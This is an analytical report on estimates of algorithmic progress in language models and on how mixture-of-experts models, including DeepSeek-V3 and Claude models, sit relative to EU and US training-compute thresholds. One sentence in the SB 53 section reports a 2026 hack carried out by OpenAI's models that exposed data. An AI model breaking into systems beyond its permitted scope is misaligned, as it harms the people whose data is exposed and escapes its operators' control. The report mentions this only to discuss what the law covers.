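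A critic of the paper raised this objection online, arguing that studies designed to find scaling laws for sparse models report larger gains that also depend on scale. The critic thought a gain of around 8 at the current frontier was more likely than a constant 2 or 3. The critic argued in part that these studies use many small experts, as the best recent models do, while much of the older evidence comes from designs with a few large ones.

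Using a gain of 7 instead of 2 would multiply the reconstructed total by 3.5, from 3,360 to about 11,800. The gap to Ho and colleagues' figure would shrink from 6.5-fold to less than twofold. If the larger gain also counts as scale-dependent, the scale-dependent share of the total rises from 88 to 97 per cent.

The increase of 3.5 is an upper limit, because it assumes that a better sparse design keeps its full advantage when combined with the other changes. The predicted gain from the changes made after 2017 shrank from 3.55 to 1.33 when they were combined. If the extra 3.5 shrank as much, the total would rise only to about 4,500. The paper includes no experiment showing how mixtures of experts interact with the other changes.

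In the revision, Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better ways of choosing the number of experts may bring gains that depend on scale. They reply that these methods came after 2023, when the period they cover ends, and leave a dedicated study to future work. This is a good answer to the sevenfold figure, which comes from a 2025 design that activates about one expert in thirty, but a weaker defence of a constant factor of 2. GPT-4, from March 2023, reportedly used two of its 16 experts per token. At that ratio, the Ling team's formula gives a gain of 3.6 at 10^22 FLOP, although it assumes finer experts than GPT-4's. For 2023 models, a range from 2 to 3.6 is more defensible than either 2 or 7 and would put the total between 3,360 and about 6,000.

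Steven Byrnes, who describes himself as far from an expert on language models, reaches a similar range in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He puts the gain from mixtures of experts at 2, or perhaps 3 after a reader pointed out refinements in the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Multiplying this by 1.5 for a group of smaller changes and by 2 for tricks that Gundlach and colleagues left out gives 6 to 9. He concludes that, apart from the transformer itself and well-chosen training settings, changes to the core learning method have probably brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. Most of his inputs come from Gundlach and colleagues, so his estimate is not independent evidence. It is also sensitive to the same factor, the gain from sparse models, and would rise to 21 if that gain were 7.

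### Progress depends on the reference method

When gains depend on scale, even a correct count of compute doesn't give a single rate of progress, because the rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers whose training compute grows at the historical rate of about 4.1-fold a year. Although the method stays the same, its compute-equivalent gain over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, while its gain over dense transformers stays at 2.

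The growth in the transformer's advantage over LSTMs follows from their scaling exponents. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C raised to the ratio of the transformer's exponent to the LSTM's. A transformer without the post-2017 changes has an exponent of 0.089, which makes the ratio 1.33. Its advantage therefore grows as C^0.33, or 59 per cent a year when compute grows 4.1-fold a year. With the modern transformer's exponent, the advantage grows 73 per cent a year.

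The rate of progress measured against dense transformers is zero only if the gain from sparsity is constant. By the Ling team's formula, the gain over dense transformers of a model that activates 3.1 per cent of its experts would grow by about 15 per cent a year at the same growth in compute, without any new idea. An analyst could get a zero rate by using the sparse model itself as the reference, since its gain over itself is always 1.

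Byrnes uses the same reasoning to argue that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of Ho and colleagues' method, which would record yearly progress even if researchers had discovered nothing after the transformer.

Estimates of the transformer's contribution support this criticism. Ho and colleagues, whose equation uses the same exponents for all architectures, estimate a 9.6-fold gain, with a 90 per cent range from 4.3 to 34.5. Gundlach and colleagues' curves imply a gain of about 1,300-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, assuming that developers follow the Chinchilla split of compute between parameters and data. If the second estimate is closer to the truth, much of the progress that appears steady from year to year in Ho and colleagues' equation came from the transformer becoming more valuable as training runs grew.

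Ho and colleagues tested for this possibility using equations with separate exponents for transformers and with exponents that changed over time. Some predicted new data nearly as well as the simpler equation, which they chose because the changes in exponents looked small. But about 80 per cent of their models with known compute lie between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, and published results vary in so many other ways that the data may be too noisy to settle the question. Whitfill (2025) raised a separate concern about selection bias, which Gundlach and colleagues cite as a reason the true total may be about ten times lower.

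For a forecast, the choice of reference matters more than the exact contribution of sparse models. If most of the gain depends on scale, algorithmic progress should slow when growth in training compute slows, but progress should continue if the gain comes from a steady flow of inventions that work at any scale.

### Newer estimates and the role of data

A more recent estimate is higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. They then assumed that

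capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where b measures the quality of a model's algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three families, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, whose members share the same training method. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models at any time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

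The range is wide, from 1 to 50, mainly because the three families gave different values of k. A second calculation, which follows the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, gave a factor of 9 a year, with a range of 3 to 40. Both calculations assume that progress is the same at every scale, because the team had too little data to test this.

If a wrong parameter count overstated a model's compute tenfold, its b would fall by 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39, equivalent to 1.3 years of progress. Most of the team works at Epoch AI, whose compute estimates count only active experts. If the study used those estimates, b correctly includes the gain from sparsity. But the models that determine k are all dense. If sparse models gain more from each increase in compute than dense ones do, as the Ling team's results suggest, some of the measured rise in b is again an effect of scale.

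| Source | Basis | Yearly gain | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | perplexity, 2014 to 2023 | 3.0 | 7.5 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | reconstruction against LSTMs, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1 | 11 months |
| Byrnes | core learning method since 2018, without the transformer | 1.3 | 32 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | benchmark scores, to 2025 | 6 | 4.6 months |

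The rise from 3 to 6 does not establish that progress has accelerated, because the two ranges overlap almost completely and the studies measure different things. Carefully chosen training text can greatly improve scores on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, but it would improve perplexity on Wikipedia articles less. The newer study also includes models trained to reason at length, a form of progress that the older one left out.

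Better data is the main rival explanation for recent gains. Gundlach and colleagues discuss it and cite a September 2026 piece by Patel and Han titled *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. If that claim is right, much of what these studies call algorithmic progress is better text, and architectural changes such as mixtures of experts account for less of the total than their prominence suggests.

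Ho and colleagues' older results are compatible with this view. Their fit attributed practically all progress to better use of data and none to better use of parameters. But they could not tell whether models had learned more from the same text or been trained on better text. When they restricted the fit to models trained on the benchmark's own training text, the halving time was 5.7 months, about the same as before. This suggests that better text isn't the whole explanation, although those models may also have trained on other material.

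Direct comparisons of datasets give mixed results. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large study in which most historical web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another in training efficiency at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. The same study introduced a dataset with a claimed 10-fold gain. Byrnes considers nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests at about 1/600 of the training cost. By his rough guess, better data cut the cost by a factor of 8, cheaper hardware by 6, better learning methods by 5 and more efficient use of the hardware by 2.5.

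The effects of data and sparsity are also hard to separate. Because sparse models need more tokens, a developer who has collected more good text can gain more from adding experts. An experiment that changed only the data or only the architecture would not measure the extra gain from changing both.

Gundlach and colleagues left data and tokenizers out of their 3,360-fold total because the estimates were too uncertain. Their literature review suggests gains of up to 3-fold from data and 1.68-fold from tokenizers. Multiplied together with no discount for interactions, these would account for a factor of 5 out of the missing 6.5. Raising the sparse factor from 2 to 7 would account for a factor of 3.5. All three together come to almost 18, far more than the gap, so the size of the gap can't be used to work out how much sparse models contributed. Measuring their contribution would take experiments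 that train sparse and dense models on the same data across a wide range of compute, using designs available in 2023.

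## DeepSeek-V3 and the European Union's thresholds

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The model has 671 billion total parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. V3's estimated training compute is about a third of that threshold if only active parameters are counted, and about six times the threshold if all parameters are.

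### Two thresholds and a list of criteria

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how the Commission interprets the Act. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. They use two amounts of training compute:

- Above 10^23 FLOP, a model that can generate language, or turn text into images or video, normally counts as a general-purpose model. Its provider must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.
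- Above 10^25 FLOP, the Commission presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

The lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not a general-purpose model, while an exceptionally versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is. The higher threshold creates a rebuttable presumption. A provider that expects to cross it must notify the Commission within two weeks, which can mean before training begins. The provider can then argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it bears the burden of proof.

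The Commission derived the lower figure from a recital in the Act, which describes models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general. It estimated the training compute of eight models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters at 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the drafts, shows that the consultation paper proposed 10^22 FLOP. The Commission raised the figure after dropping examples that academic groups and non-profits had trained for research.

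The recital doesn't specify which parameters to count. Ling-mini-beta, the sparse model from the Ling team's experiments, has 17.5 billion total parameters but only 0.85 billion active ones, so it reaches a billion only if the count includes inactive parameters. Its training compute was about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, well below 10^23. Using total parameters in the compute formula would give 1.05 × 10^23, just above that threshold.

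The Commission can also designate a model that falls below 10^25 FLOP, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons, lists some of them: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the amount of training compute and the number of registered end-users. "Number of parameters" most naturally means the total, so this is the only part of the scheme in which V3's 671 billion parameters could count against it. The parameter count is one factor among several, unlike the binding two-trillion-parameter test in China's draft export rule.

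### How the Commission counts training compute

Providers may use any method of estimation if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. The guidelines describe two methods. One is the usual hardware-based estimate from chip time, peak speed and utilization. The other, based on the model's architecture, is

compute = number of training passes × operations in one full pass

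where a full pass is a forward pass plus a backward pass. For "some dense" large language models, the European Commission allows the shortcut 6 × P × D, in which P is the total number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

The guidelines' annex on compute has no formula for sparse models. The general architecture-based method still leads to the active-parameter count, because it counts operations and an idle expert performs none. But applying the shortcut to a sparse model, with P defined as the total parameter count, would overstate compute by the ratio of total to active parameters. One sentence telling providers to use active parameters would prevent this. The abstract of the Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* lists complex architectures among the difficulties in estimating compute and notes the need for standardized methods.

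For the 10^25 threshold, providers must add up all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities:

| Included | Left out |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and all other updates to the parameters | Evaluations and safety tests |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any existing weights merged into the model | Training a "parent" model for distillation |
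| | Training auxiliary models, such as reward models |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data |
| | Recomputing intermediate results to save memory |

Because recomputation is left out, a run counts at 6 FLOP per active parameter per token even if the chips performed 8. The list does not mention the padding that some MoE software adds, but padding contributes nothing to capabilities, so the general principle suggests leaving it out too. Numerical precision does not affect the count, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one.

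All later development of a model by the same provider counts as part of that model. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 by training V3 further, so R1's compute includes V3's. R1 would cross 10^25 FLOP only if this further training had taken about twice as much compute as V3's pre-training.

### DeepSeek-V3 by both counts

The two calculations for V3 are:

- with active parameters, 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP
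- with total parameters, 6 × 6.71 × 10^11 × 1.48 × 10^13 = 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The lower figure is the legally relevant one because it estimates the operations the chips carried out. To reach 10^25 operations with 37 billion active parameters, DeepSeek would have had to train V3 on 45 trillion tokens, three times as many as it used.

Mistral Large 2, a dense model from the French company Mistral, has less than a fifth of V3's total parameters. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold and more than six times V3's.

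Other large sparse models also fall below the threshold or close to it. Kimi K2, with a trillion total parameters, took about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion total parameters, of which 104 billion are active. Training it on K2's 15.5 trillion tokens would take 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just short of the threshold, and training it on about 16 trillion would cross it.

### Checking the figure against chip hours

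DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives 2.788 million chip hours for the whole training process, of which 2.664 million went to pre-training. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed for these calculations but slower connections between chips. An outsider who knows only the hours has to assume a peak speed and a utilization:

| Peak speed used | At 30% utilization | At 50% utilization |
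|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 989 trillion operations per second | 3.0 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| 8-bit, 1,979 trillion operations per second | 6.0 × 10^24 | 9.9 × 10^24 |

The largest of these estimates is within 1 per cent of the threshold, and its assumptions look reasonable. DeepSeek did most of V3's large matrix multiplications in 8-bit arithmetic, and the Commission assumes 50 per cent utilization in its worked examples.

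The estimate is still about three times too high, because V3's training reached far less than 50 per cent of the 8-bit peak. Dividing 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the pre-training hours gives 343 trillion operations per second for each chip. That is 35 per cent of the 16-bit peak, which is normal for a large run, but only 17 per cent of the 8-bit peak. The 8-bit share is low because some steps ran at higher precision and because moving data takes time however fast a chip can multiply. A provider can avoid the problem by measuring utilization against the same peak speed used in the estimate.

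The active-parameter figure is slightly low because it leaves out the attention computation that depends on context length. For V3's dimensions and its 4,096-token training context, this adds between 14 and 28 per cent, depending on whether one counts the comparisons with later tokens that the model ignores. The figure also omits a small extra module that learned to predict one token further ahead, and the later training that extended V3's context. Including all of these brings the total to between 4 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding the full 30 per cent margin of error would still leave V3 well below 10^25.

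### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, who wrote before V3 existed, defend compute thresholds as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. Training compute is easy to calculate, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. Outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without learning how the model works. It also rises with cost, so a threshold spares small developers. Capability tests are a better guide to risk, but nobody can run them until a model exists, and the number of users is unknown until its release. Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute to trigger notification and evaluation, and base most decisions about safeguards on the evaluation results.

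V3's compute falling below the threshold is a smaller problem if the threshold serves as a filter than if it serves as a final test of danger. V3 is still subject to regulation as a general-purpose model, because its compute is about 33 times the lower figure of 10^23. DeepSeek put it on the market before August 2025, so the company has until August 2027 to comply. DeepSeek publishes V3's weights, which may free it from some documentation duties if the licence meets the Commission's conditions. Models with systemic risk do not qualify for this exemption.

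Heim and Koessler acknowledge that better algorithms weaken the link between a given amount of compute and risk, though they think this might happen gradually. V3 roughly fits a gradual trend. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023. If the compute needed for a given performance falls threefold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, matching GPT-4 would have taken about 3 × 10^24 FLOP when V3 came out 21 months later. V3 was the stronger model, so progress was somewhat faster than this, but still consistent with a gradual trend.

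The EU counts cumulative training compute, whereas Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training. They argue that scaling laws describe pre-training compute, and that repeated fine-tuning, often by other companies, is impractical to track. They also put fine-tuning at usually about 1 per cent of pre-training compute, and at most about 14 per cent in the large models they knew of. This last argument is weaker now that developers use large amounts of compute to train models to reason. The EU's count includes that compute.

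### The case that efficient models undermine the threshold

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed threshold to work. Her evidence included small models that outperform much larger ones released a year or two earlier. She preferred thresholds that change with the models released each year, combined with other measures of risk. Heim and Koessler replied that her paper raises relevant challenges but lacks nuance about the purpose thresholds can serve.

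Hooker also pointed out that policymakers had not specified how to count training compute for mixture-of-experts models, including whether to add up the compute used to train each expert. For experts trained together in one model, this doesn't matter, because the sum is the same as the total given by the active-parameter rule.

Her broader objection is harder to answer, because a correct count of operations can still understate what a sparse model is able to do. V3 would exceed 10^25 FLOP in effective compute, relative to a dense model, if its design brought a compute-equivalent gain of more than about 3. The published estimates of that gain fall on both sides:

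| Way of counting V3 | FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Operations performed | 3.3 × 10^24 | no |
| Operations × 2, Gundlach and colleagues' factor | 6.6 × 10^24 | no |
| Geometric-mean size of 158 billion parameters | 1.4 × 10^25 | yes |
| Operations × 7.2, the Ling team's measured saving | 2.4 × 10^25 | yes |
| Total parameters | 6.0 × 10^25 | yes |

For each token, V3's router picks 8 of 256 experts, and one shared expert processes every token. V3 is about as sparse as the model in which the Ling team measured its sevenfold saving, so a gain above 3 is plausible. But the Ling measurement comes from a much smaller training run.

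Epoch AI provides some independent evidence. It fitted curves relating benchmark scores to training compute to estimate the compute of closed models, then checked the method on models whose compute was known. For DeepSeek-V2, V3's sparse predecessor, the method estimated 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. This was the largest error among the individual models listed. Sparsity cannot explain all of it, because the method also overestimated the compute of two dense models, Qwen2.5 72B by a factor of 1.9 and a Llama 3 model by 3.2.

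CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, later made a more legal version of the objection. It describes the compute thresholds as a significant shift away from the technological neutrality of the original AI Act proposal, which regulated systems according to their use. Counting operations is neutral in one sense, because a multiplication in an expert counts the same as any other. But a dense model and an equally capable mixture-of-experts model can have different duties if the second was trained with a third of the compute.

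### Cheap training and deliberate avoidance

A developer can fall below a threshold because it found a way to train a model with less compute or because it set out to avoid the rules. Heim and Koessler see better algorithms as ordinary technical progress and think deliberate avoidance is difficult. With a given architecture and training method, cutting compute generally produces a weaker, less risky model.

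DeepSeek seems to have limited V3's training compute to save resources rather than to stay below the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Google was already building sparse models in 2020, before the Commission had proposed the Act, and V3 came out seven months before the duties for general-purpose models applied. DeepSeek could also have used two or three times as much compute and remained below the threshold. American export controls limited the chips it could buy, which gave it a more obvious reason to economize.

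A developer that did want to avoid the threshold would have several options under the counting rules:

- It could plan a run that ends just short of 10^25. With the 30 per cent margin, an estimate of 9.9 × 10^24 made in good faith is compatible with a true figure of almost 1.3 × 10^25.
- It could train a very large model, keep it off the market and sell a smaller model distilled from it. The smaller model's total would include the cost of generating private training data but not the cost of training the parent.
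- It could publish its synthetic data, after which the compute used to generate the data would no longer count.

The distillation exclusion matters most, because generating a trillion tokens with a model of V3's size takes about 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP, while training the parent could take hundreds of times as much. None of these options requires a sparse model, and all of them also have legitimate uses. DeepSeek, for example, used outputs from an R1-type model to fine-tune V3. Regulators would therefore find it hard to infer a developer's motive from its methods.

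### Designation by capability

The Commission can designate a model whose capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, so it doesn't need to establish a motive. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The additional duties begin when the Commission informs the provider, which must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

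V3's successor R1 made DeepSeek widely known in January 2025, and officials soon had to say how the Act would apply. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told Pinsent Masons that many models had probably crossed the threshold already, but that DeepSeek had matched leading models with less compute. He said that the threshold should change over time and that benchmarks should supplement it. He added that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could designate models based on their capabilities, but he did not say that it would designate DeepSeek's.

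Pinsent Masons' analysts noted that his two observations support opposite changes to the threshold. Raising it would reduce the number of models covered, while lowering it would take account of DeepSeek's efficiency. The analysts thought the AI Office was highly likely to at least consider designating a product as popular as DeepSeek's, whether or not it met the threshold.

Designation has a practical weakness for sparse models. Until the Commission adopts further criteria, providers have to notify it only when a model crosses a compute threshold. The Commission or its scientific panel therefore has to find capable models below the threshold on its own. V3 was easy to notice, but they might miss a less famous model with the same design.

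The European Commission says that "high-impact capabilities" means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models at the time, and that it expects this level to rise. Designating V3 was therefore more plausible in early 2025 than it is in December 2026, when the leading models are far more capable.

### How many models are above the threshold

In a mid-2025 list, Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models estimated to have taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train. None was from DeepSeek. Another 22 were probably below the threshold, but the researchers could not rule out that some were above it.

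Several entries are uncertain for the reason DeepSeek-V2 illustrates. Google has described Gemini 1.5 Pro as a mixture of experts, and Epoch AI inferred its compute from benchmark scores, arriving at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the method overestimated Gemini 1.5 Pro's compute by even half as much as it overestimated DeepSeek-V2's, the true figure would be below the threshold. Epoch AI puts the method's average error at a factor of 2.2.

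The number has certainly grown since. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. They projected the total compute available for AI, assigned 30 to 40 per cent of it to training released models, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast for models above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in American laws, was 81.

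Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median forecast of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It counts V3 and R1 as one model, in line with the Commission's view of a model's life cycle.

The number of models the EU regulates may differ from both forecasts, because some models are never offered in Europe and companies that modify an existing model can acquire duties of their own. The spread of sparse models doesn't necessarily lower the forecast totals. A developer that can get the same performance from a third of the compute may save the money or spend it on a better model, and the forecasts assume that spending on large training runs continues to grow.

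### Raising, lowering or replacing the threshold

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without a new law, and Article 51 of the AI Act requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with technology. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, July 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, and a way for providers to rebut the classification.

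A year and a half later, the threshold is still 10^25 FLOP. LexisNexis' news summary *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), based on an internal note seen by the news service MLex, listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year and work on the criteria for systemic risk among the tasks to be put aside. In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold.

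The EU amended other parts of the Act in 2026, but the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the law as of 27 July, still sets the threshold at 10^25. The rules for AI models became enforceable on 2 August, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Commission can now fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

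Most of the pressure is for a higher threshold, which would leave efficient sparse models even further below it. At 3 × 10^25 FLOP, for instance, Mistral Large 2 would no longer be covered, and V3 would be at about a tenth of the threshold instead of a third. Lowering the threshold enough to include V3 would also work badly, because it would include weaker models that took more compute to train. A threshold of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would cover Qwen2.5 72B, at 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and many other dense models that are weaker than V3.

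A relative threshold would address the growing number of models but not sparsity. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and forecast that it would capture a stable median of 14 to 16 new models a year. The largest run they recorded for 2024 took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have put the limit at 3.8 × 10^24 when V3 came out. V3's compute would have been slightly below that limit by the usual rule and slightly above it with attention included. Within two months xAI released Grok-3, which Epoch AI estimates at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and the limit would have risen to more than ten times V3's compute.

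The Commission has also commissioned research on measures other than compute. One of the six studies in its published series (European Commission, 2025) proposes a way to identify high-impact capabilities directly, and another examines a model's reach. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* explains that reach is the number of people who use a model. Neither measure depends on how many experts process a token, so a sparse model would get no advantage from its architecture. Both are available later than compute, and reach can't be measured until after release.

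## Claude models under the American 10^26 threshold

American state laws on advanced AI apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models released that year with less compute than the American threshold, including some that had advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their training compute had usually been too high. A sparse architecture is one way to keep the training compute of a very large model under the threshold, but Anthropic has not published the architecture of any Claude model.

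### From an executive order to state law

The 10^26 threshold comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order required companies to tell the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Both figures were provisional, and the Department of Commerce could replace them. In January 2025, days before President Trump revoked the order, the Biden administration used 10^26 again in an export rule, the AI Diffusion Framework, to define what Kumar and Manning list as "controlled models". The Trump administration dropped that rule too.

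By then California had tried to put the 10^26 threshold into state law. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. It had a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a covered model, and a new state body would have set the main compute threshold from 2027. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill and signed a narrower one, SB 53, a year later.

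New York's RAISE Act also began with a cost test. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes a version that covered models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs, as well as models distilled from them if the distillation cost more than $5 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act adopts California's definition of a covered model, which has no cost test or distillation clause. Illinois has since enacted SB 315, which uses the same threshold. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

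| Measure | Compute test | Test in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2023 (revoked) | over 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | none |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | over 10^26, or 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | training cost over $100 million for the original model |
| RAISE Act, earlier version | over 10^26, or distilled from such a model | compute cost over $100 million, or $5 million if distilled |
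| SB 53 and the final RAISE Act | over 10^26, including later training | revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties |

Supporters of SB 53 treated 10^26 operations as a sign that training was expensive. A statement reproduced in a California Legislature analysis describes the companies concerned as spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. That figure is about right for recent hardware. An H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its 16-bit peak would need about 70 million hours to perform 10^26 operations, which at $3 an hour costs $210 million. The cost will fall as chips improve, so smaller companies will gradually be able to afford that many operations.

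### Which operations count

California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance, gives the definition in New York's RAISE Act in nearly the same words. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

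Neither definition mentions parameters. An idle expert performs no operations, so a sparse model's compute count depends on its active parameters. Low-precision arithmetic doesn't lower the count, since an integer operation counts as much as a floating-point one.

SB 53 is much less detailed than the European Commission's guidelines. It has no formula, margin of error or list of exclusions. The EU excludes the recomputation of intermediate results, for example, while SB 53 doesn't mention it. If recomputation counts, a run that repeats its whole forward pass reaches 10^26 when the usual rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token gives only 7.5 × 10^25. It is also unclear from the text whether a developer must count the compute used to generate synthetic data, or to train a larger model from which it distils a smaller one.

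How many duties a developer has depends on its revenue. Any company that has trained a frontier model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer". Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York adopted the same revenue test in place of one based on compute.

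One model above the threshold is enough to make a company a frontier developer, but most of SB 53's duties then apply only to the models that are themselves above it. For a less compute-intensive model from the same company:

- the safety framework need not cover it
- the company need not publish a transparency report when it releases it
- the law encourages reports of critical safety incidents but does not require them

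Whistleblower protection is an exception, since it covers employees who report a specific and substantial danger from any of the company's foundation models, whatever its training compute. Anthropic's statement matters even if the company has trained other models with more than 10^26 operations, because the law may cover the company without applying its main duties to some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier.

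SB 53's coverage depends on the harm an incident causes as well as on compute. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not apply to a 2026 hack by OpenAI's models. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk, so a break-in that only exposed data could go unreported even if the model had far exceeded 10^26.

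### What Anthropic disclosed

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year had taken under 10^26 operations to train, in many cases considerably less, and that public estimates had typically been too high. The paper is mainly about a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist to limit development by pretraining loss. Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led the 2020 study of scaling laws that produced the usual compute rule.

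McCandlish, now Anthropic's chief architect, made the same point on social media and added that it mattered for regulation. He also clarified that the figures include post-training and reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Without that clarification, the claim would have been hard to compare with SB 53, which counts those stages. For example, a model with 8 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning would be over the legal threshold.

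Anthropic gave no figures for individual models, and Kaplan's "most" allows at least two readings. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of frontier training runs, argued in the same backslashN thread that the statement is compatible with the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, having exceeded 10^26. He thought the models below it were probably Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0. The Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心 (2026), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, took the statement to cover Anthropic's main record-setting models.

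His forecast matters more for the law than the figures do. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer that placed no limits on the speed of its research might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any one training run. It would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A law that applies its threshold to each model separately would leave out most of the compute such a company used for research.

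### How outsiders estimate a closed model's compute

Before the disclosure, outsiders disagreed on whether any model had crossed 10^26. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the threshold several orders of magnitude above the current generation of models, while Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 crossed it in February 2025. Brookings must be wrong about the size of the gap, since Epoch AI had by mid-2025 identified 33 models above 10^25, a tenth of the threshold. But nobody could look up a published figure to settle whether a closed model had crossed 10^26.

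Analysts can estimate the compute of such a model from its hardware, from its active parameters and training tokens, or from its benchmark scores.

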